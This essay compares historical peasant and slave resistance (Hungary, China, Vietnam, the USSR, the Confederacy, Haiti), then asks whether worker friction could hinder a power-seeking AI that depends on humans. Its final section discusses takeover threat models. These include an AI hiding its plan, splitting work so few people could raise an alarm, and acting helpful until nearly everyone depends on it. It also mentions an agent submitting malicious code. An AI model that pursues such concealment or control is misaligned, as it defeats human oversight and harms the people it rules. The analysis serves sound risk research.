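A master might stop giving his slaves Saturday afternoon off, then restore it after they work badly for two weeks. The slaves have won something valuable, but they have also treated him as the person entitled to grant or refuse free time, and their success may make them more likely to go to him again. People on the next plantation have gained nothing, because their quarrel is with a different master. *The Paternal Institution*, a review of the book, quotes Genovese as saying that paternalism turned personal dependence into "a sense of collective weakness".

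Masters could also benefit when slaves complained about overseers. Commonplace's *a nettlesome classic turns twenty five*, an essay on the book's influence, counts the three-way negotiation between planters, overseers and slaves among the book's lasting ideas. A slave beaten by an overseer might appeal to the planter. If the planter took the slave's side, the slave was safer and the planter looked like a protector.

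Genovese thought slaves acquiesced in paternalism but rejected slavery. In an exchange of letters (Genovese and Fredrickson 1976), fellow historian George Fredrickson called this distinction metaphysical. He thought paternalism was simply a device that might have been used to control slaves, and that acquiescing in it meant accommodating to white rule. He is right that a master would see little difference from day to day, but, as with resignation in Sedaka, the difference would matter once people had a chance to leave.

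Genovese's argument about paternalism explains why resistance could be both common and limited, but it depends on masters and slaves feeling some obligation to each other. Slaves also bargained because they had no better option, as Delia and Virginia did with Ballard. If they bargained only because they feared something worse, fear explains their restraint and paternalism adds little.

### Safety valves and rehearsals

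Genovese also saw small acts as safety valves, much as Frederick Douglass had seen slaves' holidays. On this view, a ruler can safely tolerate some grumbling, mockery and petty theft, and may even be wise to encourage them.

Scott argues that hidden dissent prepares people for open defiance. He thinks subordinates continually test what they can get away with. Someone unusually brave or angry says slightly more in public than the rules allow. If nobody punishes him, others do the same, and what he said becomes normal. When the ruler weakens, people say and do openly what they have long said and done in private.

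Scott describes a similar process with theft, using a passage from the novelist Balzac. A peasant family called the Tonsards begins by hiding a few green branches among the dead wood they gather. Nobody stops them, and after twenty years they take the wood as if they owned it and live almost entirely by theft. Balzac disapproved of such people and was writing fiction, so the story is weak evidence. Even if real families behaved this way, the story would not show theft leading to revolt, because the Tonsards become bolder thieves but never rebel. Balzac also says that peasants secured many such rights during the Revolution and its aftermath, so the collapse of authority allowed them to keep what they had taken.

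Kuran's model allows for both views. Complaining to friends may make people feel less false when they bow to the landlord, which would make bowing easier and slow them to rebel. But the same conversation may also teach them that their friends hate the landlord too, which would make them quicker to rebel. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much people already know about each other. A stranger from another village may learn much more from these complaints than a tenant who has heard them for twenty years.

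Scott says that open conflict often means quiet resistance is failing, or has succeeded so well that it has caused a crisis. Both are possible, but this makes his own claim harder to test. If revolt can follow either failure or success, a revolt doesn't by itself show that earlier resistance had prepared people for it.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what should happen if punishment becomes less likely or if workers win a concession.

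| Explanation | If punishment becomes much less likely | If workers win a concession |
|---|---|---|
| Modest aims | People take more, then stop when they have enough | Resistance falls |
| Danger | People soon make their claims openly | Little changes unless defiance also becomes safer |
| Hidden agreement | Nothing may happen until a few people act openly, and then many may follow | A public concession encourages people elsewhere, but a secret one does not |
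| Ruler's margin | The ruler loses more, but stays while he still profits | The ruler looks for cheaper methods or other workers |
| Paternalism | People press the master harder to meet his customary duties | The quarrel ends and his authority survives |
| Safety valve | People who have had outlets for their anger are slower to rebel | Anger fades |
| Rehearsal | People who have talked and resisted together rebel sooner | People test a larger demand |

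Small acts may seldom have become overthrow because rebellion was dangerous, because people didn't know how many others agreed with them, and because rulers could withstand small losses. These explanations are compatible. People who are afraid conceal what they do, which keeps them from learning how many others agree. While they resist separately, their ruler can usually absorb the losses or deal with them one at a time. Evidence for one explanation is therefore not evidence against the others.

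The explanations based on modest aims and hidden agreement conflict more directly, because they differ on what people privately wanted. A secret ballot on whether the ruler should go would help to decide between them. The closest evidence from Sedaka is that poor villagers had never raised land reform but supported it enthusiastically when Scott asked. They wanted more than their resistance had tried to get. But they could favour land reform without wanting to remove the government, which would have had to carry it out.

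Publishing the result of such a ballot while leaving the punishments unchanged would also help to distinguish hidden agreement from fear. If defiance then spread, not knowing how many others agreed with them must have partly held people back. If defiance did not spread, either people already knew how many others agreed or they were too frightened for that knowledge to matter.

Genovese and Scott disagree most clearly about what happens after workers win a concession. A study could compare their views by following workers for several years afterward. Genovese's account would look better if the workers stopped resisting until their master broke the new arrangement, and Scott's would if they kept asking for more and people who had never resisted began to join them. Workers might also stop resisting under a strong master but keep asking for more under a weak one, so the study would need to include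 both kinds of master.

Evidence of hidden discontent would have to date from before anyone knew the outcome. Kuran points out that a revolution reveals so many hidden conflicts that almost any writer can afterwards explain why it was bound to happen. A former tenant who says after the landlord has gone that he always hated him may be telling the truth, but saying so is now to his advantage, just as silence was before.

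## Cases where small acts did and did not add up

Peasants in Hungary, China and Vietnam withheld grain and labour from collective farms, and all three governments made at least some concessions. Soviet peasants did much the same around 1930, and millions of them starved. In the American Confederacy, deserters and slaves weakened a state that was already fighting for survival. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, slaves revolted openly and ended their masters' power.

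Asking the same questions about each case makes the cases easier to compare. What did people withhold, and how badly did the ruler need it? Did local officials help hide it? What force could the ruler use, and what shock came from outside? Did the ruler concede, collapse or crush the resisters?

### Hungary and its vanishing land

Hungary's Communist leader, Mátyás Rákosi, announced a programme of collective farming in August 1948. Meanwhile, the state took crops from individual farmers by quota. In *Communist Agricultural Policy and the First Wave of Collectivisation in Hungary*, Horváth (2019) writes that officials made no allowance for bad weather, next year's seed or the family's own food. Farmers with 20 to 25 hold (a hold is about 1.4 acres) owed almost three times as much per hold as poor peasants with five or less.

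Peasants avoided confrontation. According to Scott, they milked cows in secret, slaughtered pigs at night, hid sheep in wells and forged birth certificates to get the smaller quotas set for people over 65. They also under-reported their land, and local officials often went along with this because a village with less recorded land had less to deliver. The state responded by making everyone thresh on a shared floor, which Horváth says defeated the peasants' tricks for saving grain.

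Scott cites two figures for Hungary from István Rév's article *The Advantages of Being Atomized* (1987). By 1954, an estimated 1.3 million acres of arable land had disappeared from the records. By 1953, the state had put more than 20 percent of the village population in prisons and internment camps.

The acreage is plausible, since it comes to about 6 percent of the country's cultivated land and officials had many chances to lose track of it. According to a national report, *The Crimes of the Communist Regime in Hungary* (2010), about 180,000 people offered the state more than a million hectares in 1949–52 because they could no longer make a living from it. Scott says land tended to vanish when it came under a new authority. With so much land changing hands, clerks may have lost track of some of it without peasants hiding it.

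Scott's prison figure is doubtful as stated. Ö. Kovács, in *Nútená kolektivizácia poľnohospodárstva v Maďarsku v rokoch 1948*, puts the rural population at 5.7 million around 1960, and 20 percent of that would be more than a million people. The national report counts 193,826 people found guilty between 1948 and 1956 of "endangering public supplies", the charge against peasants who failed to deliver. That is about 3 percent, and some of them may only have paid a fine. Other offences and internment without trial would raise the total, but hardly to a million. The figure would be easier to believe if it referred to households, since Hungary had about 1.2 million peasant households, and there was roughly one conviction for every six. The number of convictions is also disputed. Horváth gives only four thousand for nearly the same period, while the national report counts more than 120,000 in 1951–53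 alone.

The Hungarian government retreated in 1953, when a new prime minister, Imre Nagy, reduced the burdens on individual farmers and let people leave the collectives, which they did in large numbers. Scott, following Rév, credits peasant resistance with most of the liberalisation after 1954, the year he calls the worst for deliveries. But Nagy announced his programme in 1953, so the bad deliveries of 1954 can't have caused it and may partly have resulted from it. Living standards in Hungary fell by a fifth between 1949 and 1953. Peasants had helped to create the crisis, but Stalin's death in March 1953 made it much safer for a Hungarian government to respond by relaxing its demands.

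The concession did not last either. Nagy lost office in 1955 and forced collectivization resumed. Most collectives fell apart after the 1956 revolution, and only 37 percent of 3,954 were still working by January 1957. Soviet troops had crushed the revolution by then, and the new government collectivized nearly all the land between the end of 1958 and early 1961. Ö. Kovács points out that more than three-quarters of peasants had refused to join until that campaign. He found evidence of mass violence in county archives across Hungary, but according to the national report, the campaign involved relatively little violence compared with the earlier ones.

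Peasants had lost control of their land, but they still had some influence over how the collectives worked and gained better terms for their labour. In the collection *Socialist Agricultural Policy* (Sedlaček 2025), Zsuzsanna Varga examines practices that members devised for organising work, paying wages and running household plots. Officials had banned some of these practices and tolerated others before a 1967 law legalised them.

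### Who ended collective farming in China?

China's collectives survived one of the worst famines in history, which followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise rapidly. In 1989, Scott estimated that 10 to 20 million people died. Most later estimates are higher, and many are around 30 million.

Scott says that peasants then tried even harder to keep grain from the state. They under-reported land and harvests, exaggerated losses from theft and spoilage, and hoarded grain in local welfare funds. They also worked for themselves when they were supposed to be working for the collective. Local leaders often helped. One former team leader explained that if he reported income too honestly, his superiors would demand more the next year. By 1978, in Scott's account, the state could not extract more grain for industry without risking serious disorder.

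Over the next few years the government returned farming to households. Families worked their own plots, delivered a quota and kept or sold the rest. Scott argues that many of these reforms only legalised what peasants and local officials were already doing.

He relies heavily on the political scientist Daniel Kelliher, who did fieldwork in Hubei and neighbouring provinces and traced the reforms to local conspiracies, deceptions and illegal experiments. Kate Xiao Zhou went further in *How the Farmers Changed China* (1996), describing a spontaneous movement without leaders or organisation. But in 1986 Jonathan Unger had concluded from a survey of twenty-eight villages that officials above the village generally decided when to break up the collectives and what would replace them.

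Both accounts could be true, but of different villages. Suppose a few villages secretly divided their land, a sympathetic provincial leader protected them, and officials then told other villages to do the same. Researchers who studied the first villages would see peasants taking the initiative, while those who surveyed the whole country would mostly see people following orders. It is harder to tell whether the leaders had to accept what the first villages did.

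An earlier episode suggests that they did not. After the famine, officials in Anhui province let households farm their own plots, but Mao stopped this in 1962. Peasants had the same reasons for wanting household farming then as in 1978. But by 1978 Mao had died, and his successors wanted faster growth. Kelliher himself gives the state a large part in the change, arguing that its plans for modernisation made it vulnerable to peasant pressure and that it took up private farming to secure political support in the countryside.

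An article in Monthly Review, a socialist magazine, questions whether peasants won at all. It argues that the efficiency gains were smaller than usually claimed, and that breaking up the collectives took power from peasants and made later market reforms harder to resist. The argument doesn't show that peasants opposed the change, since a family could prefer its own plot and still lose bargaining power by leaving the collective. But it does show why a ruler may be glad to make a concession like this one, which left the Communist Party in control of the country even though it no longer controlled the daily work.

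### Vietnam's quieter ending

Kerkvliet (2005), in *The power of everyday politics*, makes a similar case for northern Vietnam, using the national archives and research in the villages of the Red River Delta. The government formed collective farms there in the late 1950s and enlarged them during the war with the United States, but they broke down in the 1980s. Kerkvliet argues that villagers began to dismantle the collectives themselves and undermined them so thoroughly that the government had to end them, although its ideology had not changed.

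The order of events supports him. Households were making unofficial arrangements to farm collective land before the party allowed them to contract for individual plots in 1981. The collectives had lost much of their control over farming by 1988, when the party gave households much more say in what they grew and sold. The collectives ended largely peacefully.

But villagers had tried this before. In the 1960s the party secretary of Vinh Phuc province allowed household contracts, and the national leadership made him stop. By the end of the 1970s the government was short of food, had lost its aid from China and was keeping an army in Cambodia, so it was less able to tolerate low farm output. Kerkvliet has good evidence that villagers acted first, but that alone doesn't show that the government would have followed them in easier times.

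In both China and Vietnam, leaders first stopped household farming, then accepted it a decade or two later. Peasants' evasion explains why the collectives performed badly throughout, but it can't by itself explain why the leaders changed course when they did.

### Stalin's answer to the "quiet war"

In 1921, after peasants had fought it to what Scott calls a standstill, the Soviet government gave way, allowing private trade and replacing grain seizures with a tax. By 1929–30 it was short of grain again. Peasants were hiding what they grew, selling it privately, or killing their animals to keep them from the state. Instead of giving way again, Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms.

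The novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about the brutality and the approaching famine. Stalin replied that the grain growers had committed outwardly harmless sabotage that amounted to a "'quiet' war against Soviet power". His description resembles Scott's idea of everyday resistance, but he had an obvious reason to blame the peasants for the hunger. The historian Stephan Merl, in the collection edited by Sedlaček, warns against believing secret-police reports of sabotage and thinks "resistance" is a misleading word for the actions of people fighting to stay alive. Hiding a family's last sack of grain still fits Scott's definition, even if the family has no wider quarrel with the state.

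Merl also denies that the grain shortage forced Stalin to collectivize. The final version of the first five-year plan, in May 1929, did not treat collective farming as necessary for industry and suggested waiting until 1933, when Soviet factories could supply the tractors. After the Second World War, small farmers in Eastern Europe met compulsory delivery quotas for over a decade and helped pay for industry there. Stalin could probably have kept taking grain from small farms, though he would have had to struggle with their owners for it every year.

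He cared more about control than the size of the harvest, and a ruler willing to let people starve can gain from a policy that reduces production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peasants grow 100 sacks and the state manages to collect 20. If collectivization cuts the harvest to 75 but lets the state seize 30, the state gains 10 sacks while the peasants' share falls from 80 to 45.

Stalin had the means to force collectivization on the peasants. He sent party members from the towns to supervise it and replaced many who sided with the peasants. The police deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931. One official said, "It took a famine to show them who is master here." Scott repeated a 1980s estimate that deportation, execution and famine killed at least ten million. Researchers who have since used Soviet archives mostly put deaths from the famine alone at between 5.5 and 8.7 million,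 including roughly 4 million in Ukraine and about 1.5 million in Kazakhstan.

Even so, in 1930 Stalin let members of collective farms keep private plots and a few animals, and after the famine he made these plots a permanent part of the system. But the 1930 concession is poor evidence that quiet acts worked, because the secret police recorded more than 13,000 open disturbances that year. For decades afterwards, collective farm workers did as little as they could for the state and worked hard on their own plots. Scott concedes that this could not force the government to reorganise farming; it only determined what the workers would not do willingly.

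### Deserters and slaves in the Confederacy

The Confederacy, the slaveholding states that left the United States in 1861, needed its poor white farmers to fight and its slaves to grow food. Both groups held back for different reasons.

The historian Armstead Robinson estimated that as many as 250,000 men deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription. That would be about a quarter of the Confederacy's roughly one million white men of military age. Many came from hill country where few people owned slaves. They resented laws that exempted many planters' sons, and their families were going hungry without them. Neighbours hid deserters, and Georgia's governor protected thousands of men from the draft by giving them state posts. Scott, who takes the estimate from Robinson, thinks their refusal to serve was decisive in General Lee's failure at Antietam in 1862 and in the loss of eastern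 Tennessee.

Men also desert because their side is losing, so desertion was partly a result of the Confederacy's defeats. About 200,000 men are thought to have deserted from the Union armies too, but roughly two million served in them, and the Union could replace its losses. The Confederacy had no such margin, like the estate in the earlier example that a small fall in output could ruin.

W.E.B. Du Bois argued in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) that the slaves had carried out a "general strike". In his account they waited to see whether the Union army could protect them, then left the plantations in large numbers. He thought perhaps half a million of the roughly three and a half million slaves in the Confederacy eventually took part. Each person who left stopped growing food or digging fortifications for the Confederacy and could start working for the Union. About 180,000 Black men,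 most of them former slaves, served in the Union army.

The word "strike" usefully presents flight as withdrawn labour that damaged the Confederate war effort, but it describes the organisation and aims less accurately. Nobody called the strike, and people who walked to a Union camp were not usually seeking better terms from their masters. Slaves who stayed behind often worked slowly or refused orders, which the Confederacy found harder to prevent with so many white men away. Du Bois's figure of half a million does not measure the labour they withheld.

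The Union army was essential to ending slavery. Slaves generally fled when it came near, and in Texas, which it hardly reached during the war, slavery continued until Union troops arrived in June 1865. But the army might not have won when it did without the people who fled to it. Nobody can divide the credit exactly, because flight and invasion each made the other more effective.

The war also shows the difference between a concession and an overthrow. In March 1865 the Confederate Congress agreed to recruit Black soldiers, a step its members had long considered unthinkable. This was a large concession by a government that still meant to rule. That government collapsed within weeks, and a constitutional amendment abolished slavery by the end of the year. Most former masters kept their land, however, and many freed people ended up farming it for a share of the crop.

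### Revolt in Saint-Domingue

In 1791 about half a million slaves in Saint-Domingue outnumbered white people by more than ten to one and produced much of the sugar and coffee that Europeans consumed. The French Revolution had set the colony's rulers against each other. Rich planters quarrelled with royal officials and poorer whites. Free people of colour, some of whom owned slaves, demanded equal rights.

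In August 1791 slaves in the northern plain of Saint-Domingue began burning plantations and killing their owners. In 1793 France went to war with Britain and Spain, which both invaded the colony, and Spain recruited rebel slaves as soldiers. A French commissioner, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, needed soldiers too, and in August he declared the slaves of the north free. The government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies in February 1794. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control. Black officers who had been serving France turned against it as they came to expect the return of slavery, and yellow fever killed many of the French troops. The colony declared independence as Haiti in January 1804.

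Sonthonax's decree began as a wartime concession, but it became part of an overthrow because the freed slaves were armed and the French could not re-enslave them. Hungarian peasants who left the collectives in 1953 had no comparable means of defending themselves when the government reversed its policy.

Historians disagree about how much earlier resistance contributed to the Haitian Revolution. Slaves in Saint-Domingue had been running away for generations, some for a few days and others to live in bands in the mountains. In 1758 the French executed a runaway named Makandal for supposedly leading a vast conspiracy to poison them, though frightened planters may have exaggerated it. Carolyn Fick, in *The Making of Haiti* (1990), treats flight as part of a tradition that led to the revolution. David Geggus thinks running away may instead have made revolt less likely by removing some of the people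 most inclined to rebel.

Neither view fully fits what is known about the revolt's organisers. Many of them were drivers and coachmen, whom planters trusted and allowed to travel. They planned the revolt at a gathering that drew slaves from many plantations. Flight to the mountains therefore seems less important than everyday meeting, talking and keeping quiet afterwards. Masters had depended on the drivers to make other slaves work, so losing them was like a government losing its local officials. But slaves had held such gatherings for years without a general revolt. Quarrels among their rulers gave them a much better chance of success.

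Disputes over labour continued after the overthrow. Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who governed the colony by 1801, ordered most plantation workers to stay on the estates for a share of the crop, because he needed exports to pay for his army. Many wanted their own land, and they ran away or avoided work much as they had under the French.

### The answers side by side

| Case | What people withheld | How much the ruler needed it | Local officials | Force available | Outside shock | Result |
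|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1948–61 | Crops, animals, true land figures | Badly, for towns and industry | Some hid land to lower quotas | Police, prisons, Soviet troops | Stalin's death | Concession in 1953, later reversed; looser rules in the 1960s |
| China, to the early 1980s | Grain, working time, true harvest figures | Badly, for industry | Many falsified reports | Strong, but leaders held back | Mao's death | Lasting concession |
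| Vietnam, to 1988 | Labour and care on collective land | Badly, especially after the war | Some allowed secret contracts | Strong, but leaders held back | Lost aid, war in Cambodia | Lasting concession |
| Soviet Union, 1929–33 | Grain and animals | Badly, for towns and exports | Stalin replaced many who helped peasants | Police, deportation, seizure of food | Falling world grain prices | Repression, with private plots allowed |
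| Confederacy, 1861–65 | Military service and slave labour | Desperately | Some shielded men from the draft | Weakened by the war | Union invasion | Collapse and the end of slavery |
| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Labour, then all obedience | Almost completely | Trusted drivers led the revolt | Divided at first, then a large French army | Revolution in France, foreign war, yellow fever | Overthrow |

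Every ruler in the table badly needed what people were withholding, so need alone did not decide the outcome. Stalin's need for grain made him more violent. Local officials mattered because they could hide evasion from the centre, but a ruler could replace them. Both rulers who lost power were fighting a foreign army at the time, which is the clearest difference between the cases. The governments that faced only quiet withholding made concessions or crushed it, and kept their power.

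### What six cases can't settle

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because historians noticed these cases for their dramatic results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments face widespread withholding and 10 of them change their policy. Another 100 face very little, and 10 of those also change their policy, so withholding has made no difference. Somebody who studied only the 10 governments in the first group that changed policy would find withholding before every change and might conclude that it was the cause. A list of cases chosen for their dramatic results would also leave out the Malaysian tithe, which farmers evaded for years without any change in the law.

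Each case also has a rival explanation that comparison with the other cases can't rule out, such as Stalin's death in Hungary or the loss of foreign aid in Vietnam. The Confederacy faced a richer enemy with far more men. In Saint-Domingue, yellow fever and a renewed war with Britain may have done as much as any other cause to defeat Napoleon's army. There are only six cases and at least as many possible causes, so comparing the cases in a table can't separate the effects of each cause.

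A fairer comparison would start with every country that forced peasants into collective farms, whatever happened afterwards. Two further studies in Sedlaček's collection suggest the results would vary widely. In Slovenia, Lev Centrih examined a district where five cooperatives existed by 1952 and none survived the following year. Peasants there had often joined only to escape taxes and quotas, and local officials frequently put their own interests before party policy. In Czechoslovakia, the government paid cooperatives better prices and invested in them. By the mid-1970s, according to Eduard Kubů and Jan Slavíček, villagers lived better than people in the towns, and the cooperatives lasted until the regime fell in 1989.

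## What friction could do to an AI that needs human workers

All of these rulers needed people who could hold something back. An AI system that gained power over people might need such workers too, because AI cannot yet mine ore, repair power lines or run chip factories by itself. Slow, careless or unwilling workers could get in the way of a system with harmful goals, and some people find that reassuring. No AI has held power of this kind, so the evidence consists of analogies with human rulers, calculations with invented numbers, and a few observations of people dealing with much weaker systems.

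### Why dependence might protect people

The idea that AI will need humans goes back at least to the novelist Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need humans to help them reproduce. For a long time few people defended it in print. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. While drafting the survey, one of them asked in a forum thread, *wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, for published versions of the claim that "They Will Need Us". He was sure he had heard it often, but had found only two sources.

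In a January 2026 post, Cotra, a researcher at the AI-evaluation organisation METR, calls a set of AIs self-sufficient if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died. They would probably need robots to maintain power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also cause their own end, so even a hostile AI would have a reason to keep some people alive.

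In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years. He thinks robots will long remain worse than people at handling objects and much more expensive to maintain.

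Lee also comes close to arguing that friction would protect us. He can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions exactly, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doesn't think people would put up with this, but he adds that he hopes they wouldn't, and he gives no evidence about what they would do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without human workers and citizens. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can question or refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI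 could have the same effect everywhere, by doing the work that now gives people influence. They argue for this by analogy and do not measure how much protection the dependence provides.

### Alive but ruled

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, worked out what a very powerful AI might do if people could withhold their output. His AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce. In the bleakest version of the model, nobody can punish the AI, and it has only one opportunity to take what it wants. If people produce plenty of zinc, it takes everything. They therefore produce only enough to live on, and the AI has to choose between ignoring them and paying in advance for more. It pays if

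*b* ≥ *I* / *E*

*I* is what the AI gains by ignoring people, *E* is what it gains from trade, and *b* is the fraction of *E*'s value left after the wait for delivery. If *I* is 60 and *E* is 100, the AI pays as long as a delayed delivery is worth at least 60 percent of an immediate one.

This result depends on the AI having only three options, which are to steal the zinc, ignore the people or pay them. Slaveholders could also whip people until they produced more.

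Thompson comes nearer to slavery in a version where people can't escape and the AI expects to rule them for a long time. It can take everything in the first year, after which people have little reason to produce, or it can take a moderate share every year. It prefers the yearly share if

*d* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is the haul from taking everything, *s* is what it can seize in each later year, *T* is the yearly share, and *d* is how much it values next year's gains compared with this year's. Suppose *S* is 100, *s* is 20 and *T* is 60. The AI then settles for the yearly share if it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

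He applies the same reasoning to an AI that enslaves people. It would give them food, healthcare and education if that let it extract more from them over time, and he thinks its self-interest would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty". Bennet Barrow's slaves had roughly that much protection. Barrow needed them alive and fit to work, but his self-interest didn't rule out whipping them to get more cotton picked.

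Thompson argues against the view that a hostile superintelligence would inevitably mean catastrophe, and the model shows how self-interest could restrain one. But the model gives workers no way to remove the superintelligence. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems might take over and keep firm control while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. History supports her by analogy, since slaveholders put up with slow work and feigned illness for generations.

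The analogy has an important limit. A planter meant to keep using slaves, so he could treat their slow work as a yearly cost. An AI trying to become self-sufficient would need people to complete a particular project and would have little use for them afterwards. Friction would hinder it mainly by delaying the project or making it fail.

### Late work and bad work

Suppose the project has twenty steps that each take a month, and each step must be finished before the next can begin. If workers make every step take 25 percent longer, the project takes 20 × 1.25 = 25 months, five more than planned.

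The AI could reduce this delay by running some steps in parallel. If it could divide the project into two chains of ten steps, the same foot-dragging would add only two and a half months. If the AI based its estimate of a month per step on how long such jobs usually take, the estimate already includes the usual shirking, confusion and sick leave, so only foot-dragging beyond that would delay the project.

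Spoiled work can do more damage if no one can fix it. Suppose a project has twenty steps, each with an independent 2 percent chance of failing. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so if a single failure ended the project, workers would stop it about one time in three.

But people can usually redo a failed job. Each step then takes 1/0.98 attempts on average, so the whole project takes 20/0.98 = 20.4 months. Failures that had a one-in-three chance of stopping the project now delay it by less than half a month.

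Failed steps that nobody notices would do much more harm than ones that workers can redo at once. If the fault became apparent only at the end, and the AI had to restart the whole project, the average time to finish would rise to about 30 months.

| Chance that each step fails | Chance that all twenty succeed first time | Average time if workers repeat only the failed step | Average time if the fault appears only at the end and everything starts again |
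|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 20.4 months | 30 months |
| 5% | 36% | 21.1 months | 56 months |
| 10% | 12% | 22.2 months | 165 months |

Some faults do stay hidden, as when Firestone's Decatur tyres passed the industry's test and later came apart on the road. But an AI that expected bad work would have good reason to test each part before using it. At the 2 percent failure rate, an extra day of inspection at each step would add about 20 days and save more than nine months if it caught every fault. Hidden faults would also endanger other people, since a badly built power station supplies hospitals as well as computers.

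Some failures would leave the AI unable to try again. Workers might ruin the only machine that could do a job, or use up a material that took years to obtain. A failure could also draw the attention of people who could still shut the AI down.

### Someone who talks and someone who refuses

An AI that was still vulnerable would have to keep its plan secret, or at least keep people unsure about it. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes how a large population of hostile AIs might do this. They could use promises, threats or deception to win allies, who would rent servers and buy property for them. Because people would officially own the property, the authorities might struggle to detect what was happening. Workers who knew nothing about the plan could help build robots with hidden controls. Karnofsky offers these as speculative examples of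 what AIs could do.

The more people understood the AI's plan, the more likely it would be that someone raised the alarm. Suppose 200 people know enough to do so, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 5 percent. An AI could therefore protect itself by dividing the work so that almost nobody saw enough of it to understand the plan.

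Everyday resistance would do little to expose the AI, because it depends on people keeping quiet. A technician who thought an order was suspicious might carry it out badly and complain to friends. That would protect him from his employer, but the authorities would learn nothing unless somebody made a report that a person with power believed.

Refusal can stop a plan even if nobody reports it. In the July 2026 incident, the open-source maintainer kept an agent's malicious code out of the project by refusing to approve it. But this was one person refusing one request, and he could read the code before deciding. A worker who fits a sealed component into a robot may have nothing comparable to inspect.

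How well refusal works depends on how many other people could do the job. Suppose each person who could do a step has a 90 percent chance of refusing. If only one person can do it, the step has a 90 percent chance of staying undone. If ten people can, all of them have to refuse, and the chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. With fifty people, it is about half of one percent. Even if a large majority of people objected, they might not prevent a step that many people could do.

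On the other hand, a plan may contain several such steps. If it has five, and ten different people could do each one, the chance that at least one step stays blocked is 88 percent. This is the most encouraging of these calculations, because the workers at the five steps don't need to know about each other. But the figure holds only if they decide independently, and a large bonus or a credible threat could change everyone's mind at once.

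### What workers would have to know and want

Workers might not know that they were serving an AI's goal, whereas people who hid grain from Stalin's officials knew who wanted to take it. The workers could have an ordinary employer, a human supervisor and a contract to build a warehouse. If they worked slowly, it would be because they disliked the supervisor or wanted a longer break, and this would harm the AI's project no more than it would anyone else's.

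An AI might also give people nothing to object to. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky suggested that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to do nothing hostile until it had become extremely capable and nearly everyone depended on it. In the meantime, it would be as helpful and honest as possible while people put it in charge of more and more. Workers might help it throughout this period because it was useful to them.

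Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that requires no secret plan, in which companies and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or better than people, and those that hold back lose out. An office worker who resisted would be resisting her employer, and might give it another reason to replace her. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption that AI will progress without interruption. Enough friction in chip factories and power stations might interrupt that progress, but foot-dragging in an insurance office would probably slow only the insurer.

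Even people who knew they were working for an AI might not think they were serving an unjust cause. It could pay them well. Doubling the wages of 1,000 technicians who earn $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which is little for a project with chip factories costing billions. The study of New Jersey police suggests that people judge pay against what they asked for or expected, so the AI could try to keep expectations low and then exceed them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If that is right, the people most able to obstruct automation might be earning more than they ever had.

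Some people would object to taking orders from an AI however much it paid. The few observations so far don't suggest widespread sabotage. Staff at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm made fun of their AI manager, but they also bought the pastries it had failed to order. They had no reason to think it meant any harm, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would treat an AI that did.

Workers would also need somewhere to talk or act without the AI noticing. Warehouse scanners already make this difficult, though friends can still cover for each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to allow much wider and more accurate surveillance, and think a state with advanced systems might predict unrest and stop it early. An estate owner hires overseers only if they recover more than they cost. If monitoring became very cheap, the AI could pursue small acts that human rulers found too expensive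 to stop.

Cheap monitoring still wouldn't tell the AI how long an unfamiliar job should take. A camera can record a technician spending two days on a pump, but if only the technician knows how to repair it, the AI may not be able to tell whether one day would have been enough. He could also say that he couldn't fix it. Feigned ignorance is most useful to people who know things the other side doesn't, so workers would probably do better by withholding expertise than effort.

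### Skills that nobody has written down

Cotra and Lee disagree about how much of this expertise an AI could acquire. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a machine needs to avoid a particular problem. If he is right, a few thousand specialists who refused to work could delay an AI for far longer than five months.

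Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on such skills, since a shortage of chips limits how fast they can grow. She adds that future systems may be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that such training would be profitable if it let companies build more factories, but he suspects that most of the routine work is already automated and that people remain to do the repairs.

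His example may exaggerate the leverage of workers who resist. If every specialist disappeared, nobody would be left to teach a replacement. In a real dispute some would probably stay, and the AI would need only enough of them to keep the machines running while it learned from them. The cameras in Lee's imaginary society would help, because the AI could learn how to repair a machine from recordings of someone doing it. Workers who wanted to remain necessary would have to hide their methods, as the operators in Roy's machine shop hid how fast they could work.

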